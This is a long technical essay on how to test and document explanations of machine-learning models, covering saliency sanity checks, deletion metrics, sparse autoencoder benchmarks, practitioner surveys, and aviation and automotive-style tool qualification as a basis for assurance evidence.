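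In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, and the researchers warn that an analyst could also mistake the maps from integrated gradients for legitimate explanations.

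Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one might both respond most strongly to it, so similar maps would not prove that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise each. A good method should highlight the digit for one network and the shape for the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the researchers saw no reason to prefer either based on such checks.

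A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate the method on the data at hand, rather than to reject it everywhere. Passing does not show that the scores explain the network's behavior, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the output as scores would pass easily.

### A deletion test, step by step

Faithfulness metrics check the scores against the model's behaviour. The Quantus library exists mainly to compute such metrics. Its first version had 27 metrics in six categories, while Captum and AI Explainability 360 had two each, according to *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022). *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), which presents a rival library for tabular data, counted 37 metrics in Quantus by 2024.

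| Category | Metrics in 2022 | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Whether features with high scores affect the output |
| Localisation | 6 | Whether high scores fall in a region that somebody has marked as relevant |
| Robustness | 4 | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Complexity | 3 | Whether a few features hold most of the score |
| Axiomatic | 3 | Whether the scores obey formal rules such as completeness |
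| Randomisation | 2 | Whether the scores respond to random changes, such as new weights |

These categories can conflict. If a network recognises a disease by a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, an explanation that highlights the logo is faithful, but it scores poorly on localisation if annotators marked the lungs as the relevant region.

Pixel-flipping, one of the faithfulness metrics in Quantus, deletes features in order of their scores and watches the output. Suppose a model computes 0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃, ignores x₄, and receives an input in which all four features are 1. The test works as follows:

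1. Run the model on the full input. The output is 0.9.
2. Replace the feature with the highest score by a chosen value, here 0. If the explanation ranks x₁ first, the output falls to 0.5.
3. Delete the remaining features in order. For the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, the outputs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.
4. Plot the five outputs and measure the area under the curve. The averages of neighbouring outputs are 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.325.

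A smaller area is better, because deleting important features early makes the output fall early. The reverse ranking gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for an area of 0.675. Random rankings average 0.5, a useful reference. Sithakoul and colleagues include such a comparison in their procedure by scoring random explanations alongside the real ones.

The image example in the Quantus paper replaces 28 pixels at a time with black. This is a risky way to test integrated gradients with a black baseline, because that method already misses dark areas that the model relies on. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the test misses the same areas.

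### When deletion breaks the input

Each deletion produces an input that may look like nothing in the training data. A photograph with a black square in the sky has four sharp edges that a network may never have seen in a real photograph. If the output falls, the network may have needed the deleted pixels, or the square may have confused it. Take a picture of a dog for which a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90:

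| Deleted patch | Probability with black fill | Probability with blurred surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The dog's head | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Empty sky | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In this invented case, the black fill makes the sky look more important than the head. A method that highlighted the sky would score best on the deletion test without describing how the network recognises dogs. Blurring avoids the sharp edges but may leave traces of the deleted object, so it isn't neutral either.

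Replacing a value with zero can make a patient record unrealistic, for example by giving a body temperature of zero, just as a black square makes a picture of the sky unrealistic. Sithakoul and colleagues list several substitutes, including the feature's mean or median and a value from another record with a different label. They use zero in their benchmark because it tends to push a neural network's output towards zero, and say that the effect of this choice needs more research.

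Deletion also underrates correct explanations when features duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if it sees either x₁ or x₂ and 0.1 otherwise, and ignores x₃. The ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ is as good as any, but the output stays at 0.9 after the first deletion and falls to 0.1 only after the second. The area is 0.5, the same as for random rankings in the earlier example. An engineer who required an area below 0.4 would reject every explanation of this model, including correct ones.

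An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the features back in order. The output would jump to 0.9 as soon as x₁ returned. The direction of the test matters, as it does with denoising and noising in activation patching. Insertion shows that x₁ is sufficient, while deletion shows that it isn't necessary. Anyone making an assurance claim has to specify whether they mean sufficiency or necessity.

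Researchers can reduce the problem of unnatural inputs by also deleting the features from the training data and retraining the model, but they are then testing a new model rather than the one they wanted to explain. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, note that randomisation, deletion and retraining tests each capture a different part of faithfulness. A method can pass one test and fail another, which leaves people disagreeing about whether it is faithful.

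### Testing the metrics

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, give an example of such a conflict. They trained a network to recognise digits on photographic backgrounds and explained it with the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They then ranked the methods using two faithfulness metrics, pixel-flipping and one that measures a correlation. The gradient came first on one metric and last on the other. Even if the code for both metrics worked perfectly, a developer would still not know which method to use.

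The researchers distinguish validity, which means that a metric measures what it should, from reliability, which means that it behaves consistently. They argue that the lack of known answers makes it impossible to establish validity but still leaves reliability open to testing. Their library, MetaQuantus, runs two kinds of check:

- **Noise resilience.** The program changes the input or the model's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same. The metric's results should hardly change.
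- **Reactivity.** The program makes a disruptive change, so that the prediction is different. The metric's results should change too.

For example, suppose a metric gives an explanation a score of 0.40. Scores of 0.41 after the slight change and 0.80 after the disruptive one would be reassuring. Scores of 0.75 and 0.42, respectively, would suggest that the metric responds mainly to noise. Both checks are necessary because a metric that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly resilient, and one that returned random numbers would look reactive.

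A metric can pass both checks and still measure the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) also warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that people can adjust a metric's parameters until their preferred method wins, or tune explanations to score well without describing the model better. In the dog picture example above, choosing the black fill would be enough. An independent reader could detect this by repeating the test with other fills, if the report states the original one.

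### What data with known answers can settle

Researchers can also create a dataset in which they know what determines the label. XAI-Bench, for instance, compares explanation methods on synthetic data, and OpenXAI can generate such data. If the label depends only on whether an image contains a triangle, a good explanation should presumably highlight the triangle.

A network may not have learnt the rule that produced its labels. For example, if most of the triangles in the images are on a blue background, the network may have learnt to look for blue. An explanation that highlights the background would then describe the model correctly but be marked wrong when checked against the labelling rule. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues make the same point about expert annotations, and conclude that only perfect knowledge of the model gives a true answer.

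A designer can make the shortcut less likely by giving every shape the same mix of backgrounds, and can check afterwards whether changing the background affects the output. Another option is to write the model by hand, as developers do when they test SHAP on 2x₁ + x₂, so that the designer knows exactly what it computes. If a method gives credit to a feature that such a model ignores, it has misidentified which features the model uses. A method that passes this test may still fail on a trained network with millions of weights, because the network may behave unlike anything a person would write. Sithakoul and colleagues chose real datasets for their benchmark for a similar reason.

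### Measuring explanations of language-model internals

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a language model's activations from a collection of learned patterns, have no answer key either. *SAEBench* (2025) compares them with eight kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations, and how few patterns it needs |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few patterns are enough to detect a chosen property, such as the language of a text |
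| Autointerpretability | Whether a language model can describe a pattern well enough to predict where it appears |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general pattern fails on cases that a more specific pattern has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and leave the others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off certain patterns stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
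| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the patterns for one property affects only the classifier for that property |
| Unlearning | Whether switching off certain patterns removes selected knowledge and spares the rest |

Accurately reconstructing a model's activations is, on its own, weak evidence about how the model works. For example, the activation (6, 2) equals 6·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1), but it also equals 4·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1). Both sums use two patterns and reconstruct the activation exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which pair the model uses, if it uses either.

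The last four evaluations in the table change the patterns and measure the consequences, so they come closer to testing causes. They still measure usefulness for particular tasks, and an autoencoder could do well at unlearning but badly at RAVEL. An autoencoder may also outperform others and still perform poorly overall. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which explanations from sparse autoencoders steered a model less effectively than simpler techniques did.

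### How often people check

Many people who publish explanations do not test them. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and described it as explainable. They counted almost any scientific assessment of the explanations as an evaluation, including a case study, but 152 of the papers (81%) had none.

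| Explanation method in the paper | Papers | Evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 10 (10%) |
| LIME | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| A combination of methods | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| A new method | 49 | 16 (33%) |

The review covers only open-access papers in English that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so its percentages may not apply to other methods or to software that companies use internally. One researcher did the full reading. Practice may also have changed since 2022.

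Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen a particular method for a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons. Of the 43, 53.5% said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 46.5% said it was popular, and 37.2% said rigorous research supported it. Nine had used only models that people can read directly. Among the other 34, who had needed a separate explanation method, 29.4% cited rigorous research.

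Of those 34 people, 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 12 had used a quantitative metric. Eight had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed so because the explanations matched expectations. Dembinsky and colleagues warn against this habit.

The sample is too small and unusual to describe the profession. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia and only nine in industry, and the researchers acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to reply. Even if the sample were random, a result of 46.5% from this many people would be compatible with a true figure from about 32% to 61%.

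Nevertheless, 76.5% of the 34 respondents reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only four of the 15 experts interviewed considered their methods sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible, because a method can be helpful without being sufficient. Neither study measured whether the explanations were true.

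### Do easy libraries make people careless?

Mainali and Weber argue that the SHAP and LIME libraries are popular partly because they are easy to use, and that papers which run them without an evaluation give the false impression that the problem of explaining a model is solved. The low figure for SHAP fits this view, as does some survey respondents' choice of a method for its convenience. But the review has no comparison group that used the same methods without a convenient library. Papers that introduce a new method also have an added reason to evaluate it, since reviewers would expect evidence that it works. Ease of use and missing evaluations therefore often go together, but these figures don't establish that one causes the other.

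Shared libraries have also made criticism easier. Hedström and colleagues built Quantus to replace improvised evaluations with repeatable ones, and included warnings that the results depend on a metric's settings. Because the programs were public, Le and colleagues could compare them and found that the infidelity of the same explanation varied enormously between programs. A researcher who suspects that a deletion score depends on filling the deleted pixels with black can test this by changing one setting in Quantus.

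This reply is convincing about what libraries make possible, but less so about how people use them. Quantus was available from early 2022, yet about two-thirds of the 34 survey respondents had not used a quantitative metric, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Convenient libraries may also move the problem from explanations to metrics, because a user can copy a faithfulness score into a report as uncritically as a saliency map. For example, BEExAI computes all its metrics with one line of code, and a user who accepts its defaults never has to think about what replaces a deleted feature.

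### Evaluation cards

Documentation could make the choices behind a metric harder to overlook. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automated metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, May 2026) proposed that anyone who publishes a new metric should add a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card. Gipiškis and Kurasova based the card on five gaps they identified across eleven surveys of the field.

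| Reporting gap | Section of the card | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Papers do not say which property a metric measures | Identity | The metric's name, its target property, and whether it involves automated tests, ordinary users or experts at work |
| Results lack the context in which they are valid | Scope and Context | The type of model and data, and every assumption |
| Few papers test a metric's sensitivity or stability | Implementation and Validation | The evidence, known failures, and ways to get a good score with a bad explanation |
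| It is often unclear whether code exists | Implementation and Validation | Whether there is an implementation, and where |
| Papers rarely discuss conflicts with other metrics | Relationships and Limitations | Related metrics, how to handle disagreements, and when not to use the metric |

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in an example card for the deletion test. In it, they warn about unnatural inputs and correlated features, and advise against using the test alone. They also recommend prioritizing deletion over insertion when a safety audit must identify which features the model cannot do without.

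The example leaves unclear whether a high or a low score is better. In it, a successful explanation has a "high" score, even though the area under the curve is smaller when the output falls early. The template has no field for the direction of the scale, so two people could fill it in completely and still interpret the same score of 0.325 in opposite ways.

The proposal does not include a test of whether cards improve evaluations. Developers would assess their own metrics and could mark a field as not applicable if they gave a reason. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and later asking reviewers to check the cards. The card is meant for papers that introduce a metric, so it would not record which fill, step size or model output an engineer chose when running that metric in Quantus.

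## What would make a library's output acceptable as assurance evidence?

Aircraft and car makers have long had to decide how far to trust the software tools they use to build and check other software. Under their rules, this depends mainly on whether a fault in the tool could cause or hide a hazard, and whether anyone would notice the fault. An assessor can ask the same questions about a library used to produce heat maps for a hospital's ECG classifier, although the rules do not cover such a classifier.

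### Tool qualification in aviation

In aviation, tool qualification is the process by which a manufacturer gets certification credit for using a tool on a particular aircraft system. The main guidance is DO-330, from the standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same guidance as ED-215. The FAA, the American regulator, accepts DO-330 as one way to comply (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

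Drone developers complained that qualification limits their choice of tools and holds back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from a user group of the two standards bodies, replies that most tools need little or no qualification. Manufacturers must qualify a tool only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody independently verifies its output. A compiler, for example, could insert errors into the program that runs on the aircraft, but projects typically leave it unqualified because engineers test that program anyway.

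The amount of work depends on what a faulty tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, sets out three criteria and the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| Criterion | What a faulty tool could do | Level for the most critical software (A) | Level for software at level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
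| 2 | Miss an error, when engineers also use its output to justify doing less of some other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while one at TQL-5 must meet only 14. At TQL-5, engineers treat the tool as a black box and need no records of how its developers built it. This would suit an open-source library whose developers never planned for certification.

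An attribution library used to check what a classifier relies on resembles a criterion 3 tool, because a faulty heat map could hide a shortcut but would not change the classifier. If the hospital also used the heat map to justify skipping a test on recordings from a second ECG machine, criterion 2 would fit better. The ventilator study comes closer to criterion 1, because its influence scores helped determine the network's training data. A developer who uses heat maps only to look for bugs claims no credit for them, so would not need to qualify the library.

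Qualification also has to be reviewed when a tool or its operating environment changes. For checking tools that manufacturers qualified under an older standard, the FAA wants an analysis of any such change, followed by renewed verification or qualification. By the same reasoning, a new release of PyTorch would mean reviewing an attribution library's qualification, even if the library's own code had not changed.

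### Tool confidence in road vehicles

Car makers follow ISO 26262, whose part 8 covers software tools. Engineers first rate the tool's impact, which Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* describes as the possibility that a malfunction introduces an error or fails to detect one. They then rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the ratings:

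- **Tool impact** is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction could not have such an effect, and TI2 otherwise.
- **Error detection** is TD1 if they are highly confident of preventing or detecting a malfunction, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is assigned TCL1 and requires no qualification. A tool rated TI2 is assigned TCL2 if its other rating is TD2, and TCL3 if it is TD3.

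If the hospital's engineers accept whatever picture the library produces, the library is rated TI2 and TD3, which puts it at the strictest level. They could argue for TD1 if they had checks that would expose almost any malfunction. The completeness check alone would not be enough. The scheme thus gives engineers a reason to work on checking results instead of qualifying the program.

Both schemes address malfunctions in the tool, so even a fully qualified program could produce an unfaithful explanation. Engineers could test whether a program computes integrated gradients to within 1%, but not whether it shows what the classifier relies on.

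None of these aviation and automotive accounts describes a qualified interpretability library. One may exist elsewhere, but in aviation a claim that a library "is qualified" would mean little without the name of the system it was qualified for. Other fields could adopt the aviation approach. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, DO-330 is not specific to any domain, but each field that uses it must define its own criteria and a way to choose the qualification level.

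### An evidence record for one heat map

Until such rules exist for interpretability libraries, a hospital can give its assessor a record that covers both the software and the explanation. In the invented record below, heat maps from integrated gradients support the claim about the M-shaped pattern.

| Entry | Example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | When the classifier reports right bundle branch block, it relies on the M-shaped deflection in channel V1 | Readers treat the picture as evidence for something broader, such as the classifier's safety |
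| Model and data | Checksum of the weights file; test set 3; all 160 recordings with this diagnosis, including wrong ones | The picture describes an older model, or somebody chose the most convincing patients |
| Library | Release 2.1.0, with its commit identifier | Someone reports a bug later, and the hospital cannot tell whether it affects the result |
| Wrapper | Release 1.4.2, with rescaling and normalisation off | Code between the script and the library alters the scores |
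| Settings | Logit for the disease, zero baseline, 200 steps, Gauss–Legendre rule, model in evaluation mode | A default changes, or a reader compares scores that measure different things |
| Environment | Date, processor, number format, versions of Python and PyTorch, saved container | Nobody can rerun the calculation, or a different computer gives a different result |
| Numerical checks | Totals within 1% of the change in output; correct scores for a formula that reads one moment in V1 | The approximation is poor, or the program mixes up signs, moments or channels |
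| Second implementation | Another engineer's plain PyTorch code; no score differs by more than 0.001 | The library or wrapper contains a bug |
| Test of the claim | Replacing the M with a normal deflection reverses 151 of 160 diagnoses; replacing an equally long stretch elsewhere reverses 6 | The scores are correct but do not describe what the classifier relies on |
| Known limits | One hospital's recordings; a zero baseline gives no score to moments where the trace is zero | Readers apply the result to other patients, or take a zero score as proof that a moment is irrelevant |
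| Maintenance | Last commit, status, date of observation and rule used | The hospital plans to rely on corrections that nobody will write |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. A container is a package that preserves a program together with the software it needs.

Some entries catch errors that others miss. Suppose that, for one recording, the disease logit is 3.1 for the patient and −1.9 for the baseline. The scores should add up to 5.0, and the library's total is 4.97, which is 0.6% lower. If the wrapper had swapped channels V1 and V2, the total would still be 4.97, but the formula that reads one moment in V1 and the second implementation would both expose the swap. Neither would catch an error in PyTorch itself.

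The test of the claim can fail even when everything above it in the table is in order. In nine of the 160 recordings, the classifier made the same diagnosis without the M, so it must have had enough other evidence. The engineers should list the nine and narrow the claim, or find out what other evidence the classifier used. They should also set the 1% and 0.001 limits before they see the results, so that they cannot loosen a limit to get a pass.

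Aviation engineers disagree about how much credit to give dissimilar tools, meaning two differently built programs that do the same job. Industry asked so often whether these could replace qualification that the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group, addressed the question in *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017). AdaCore's *Dissimilar tools* notes that DO-330 gives them as an example of an alternative method without defining what credit they receive, and reports that the group's discussion was controversial. A second program used to check a heat map should at least not be another wrapper around the same library. If the two heat maps disagree, as the Captum-based and Zennit-based ones did, the engineers should find the cause before they submit either.

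Most of the record takes little time to produce, because a script can save the versions, settings and checksum at every run, much as Alibi already stores an explanation's settings. The second implementation and the test of the claim require an engineer's judgement, so a hospital with a limited budget should focus on those two.

### Tools in an AI bill of materials

A heat map is one of many results in an assurance case, so an organisation also needs an inventory of the tools that produced them. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets, software components and tools in an AI system, could help regulators and customers trace where each part came from. In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues proposed that such lists describe assessment tools in enough detail to identify the program that produced a result. They proposed this for robustness tools, but it applies just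 as well to interpretability libraries.

They want the entry for each tool to include:

- the repository's address and the commit or release
- the date of the run, the configuration and the known limitations
- the dependencies and the supported version of the machine-learning framework
- whether the tool was active, inactive or archived at the time, with the date of the observation and the rule behind the label

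The date and rule matter because the label can change while the tool stays the same, so an undated "active" label could soon mislead readers. Suppose a library received its last commit on 1 March. Under a 180-day rule, it would be active on 1 August, after 153 days, and inactive on 1 October, after 214.

Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend keeping the container and dependency files, and advise organisations to watch for changes in the tools and prepare to replace or support critical ones themselves. They do not report a trial of the proposal. A complete entry can still describe a faulty calculation. The entry identifies the program, but to judge the result the reader also needs the numerical checks and the test of the claim from the evidence record.

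### The World Privacy Forum's 38%

Some official guidance already recommends explanation methods by name. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), written for the World Privacy Forum, reviewed more than 30 items of guidance from governments and international organisations. Eighteen met its definition of an AI governance tool, which includes questionnaires and written advice as well as software.

VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes". Kaye and Dixon counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure based on the American four-fifths rule. Under that rule, employers have reason to suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. For instance, if a company hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%. Seven of the 18 tools met the condition,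 or just under 39%:

| Organisation | Tool | What led to its inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra | Rules for public purchases of AI | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank | fAIr LAC toolkit | Shapley values |
| NITI Aayog, India | Responsible AI document | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas | SHAP, LIME and two fairness packages |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore | AI Verify | SHAP and one fairness package |
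| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Catalogue of tools and metrics | 15 entries, 12 of them for explanation methods |
| US Government Accountability Office | Accountability framework | One fairness package |

Six of the seven, or a third of the 18, mention SHAP, LIME or the Shapley values behind SHAP. The main text attributes all six to national governments, but two come from international organisations.

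The figure is therefore a count of references to disputed methods. The researchers did not test any code, so it does not measure how many tools produced wrong results. They counted Chile's rules because the rules say LIME could serve as an explanation tool. They counted a Singaporean document partly because it named SHAP and LIME, although it also warned that explanation techniques might introduce bias. The UK government's later statement that 38% of tools may use harmful metrics is easy to misread without knowing how the researchers arrived at the number.

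Their criticisms of SHAP and LIME mostly concern the methods and the people who use them. They cite a survey in which many data scientists who worked with SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and research in which people manipulated explanations. They also object to LIME's randomness, which a fixed seed removes. Defects in the code are a separate problem. SHAP's GPU program, for example, sent missing values down the wrong branch, which better user training would not have corrected. Fixing that bug also does not help someone who mistakes a score for the effect of changing a patient's blood pressure.

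Kaye and Dixon call the disputed uses "off-label", a term for prescribing a medicine for a purpose it was not approved for. The term fits the four-fifths rule when software applies it outside American hiring, but it fits SHAP and LIME less well because their inventors designed them to explain complex models. It would be more useful to know which claim a particular score can support, but the review did not examine individual explanations to find out.

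### What a place in the OECD catalogue means

A listing in the OECD's catalogue, one of the largest collections of AI governance tools, is not a sign of a library's quality. The catalogue's entry *AI Explainability 360* describes the library, lists its methods, and gives installation instructions and the numbers of stars and forks, but it reports no test of the code and no certification. The instructions name Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021, and the library is described as still in development. The entry does not show whether the library's scores are correct or how well it is maintained today.

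Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns in the World Privacy Forum's review in an interview for Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. She said that the OECD cannot vet every tool and neither endorses nor recommends those it lists. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool, but whether it has introduced one is unconfirmed.

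Kaye and Dixon propose that organisations hosting catalogues add fields for each tool's intended context, evidence that it is valid and reliable, its update process, and its sources of funding. They also suggest that developers test their tools repeatedly, including by trying to break them, and publish the results. A host could quickly check that developers had filled in the fields, but checking that the answers were true would require experts for every tool, so the host would probably have to list far fewer tools or spend much more. A cheaper first step would be to state on each entry that nobody has tested the tool, and to show the date of its last release.

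### Who should pay?

Stricter evidence requirements would take time from volunteer maintainers, who have little to spare. In Owotogbe and colleagues' sample of robustness tools, issues and proposed changes about programming interfaces took 54 days on average to resolve. If assessors demanded full qualification documents, some maintainers would probably ignore the request, and others might stop maintaining the library. Assessors could then be left with products from companies that can afford the paperwork but don't let outsiders inspect their code.

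Maintainers could help every user with little effort by numbering their releases, adding tests on models simple enough to solve by hand, and describing calculation errors in the release notes. For each error, the notes should give the first affected release and the approximate size of the mistake, which SHAP's notes leave out. Maintainers cannot reasonably assess how a hospital intends to use a heat map, because they do not know the hospital's classifier, patients or safety claim.

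Aviation already divides the work in a similar way. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the developer and the user of an off-the-shelf tool typically each carry out part of its qualification. Many vendors supply a package of qualification documents, but the user still has to establish that the package suits the environment where they will run the tool. Volunteers who give their code away can't recover the cost of such a package from customers, as vendors can, and common open-source licences such as MIT offer the software without warranty.

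An organisation that relies on an explanation as assurance evidence should therefore pay for the evidence specific to its use, including the settings, the second implementation and the test of the claim. If a company sells the same classifier to many hospitals, it is better placed to do this once than each hospital is to repeat it. Each hospital would still have to check that its own recordings and computers match the test conditions.

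Work that benefits all users needs shared funding. Suppose a thorough test suite for a library takes 20 working days to write, and the checks for one hospital take another five. Ten hospitals working separately would spend 250 days, but only 70 if they shared the suite. But each hospital would gain by waiting for another to write it. Public funders or industry groups can solve this by paying someone to write and maintain the suite. Public money already supports XAITK and Interpreto. A health regulator that wanted to accept heat maps as evidence could pay for a test suite and publish it so that maintainers could run it before every release.
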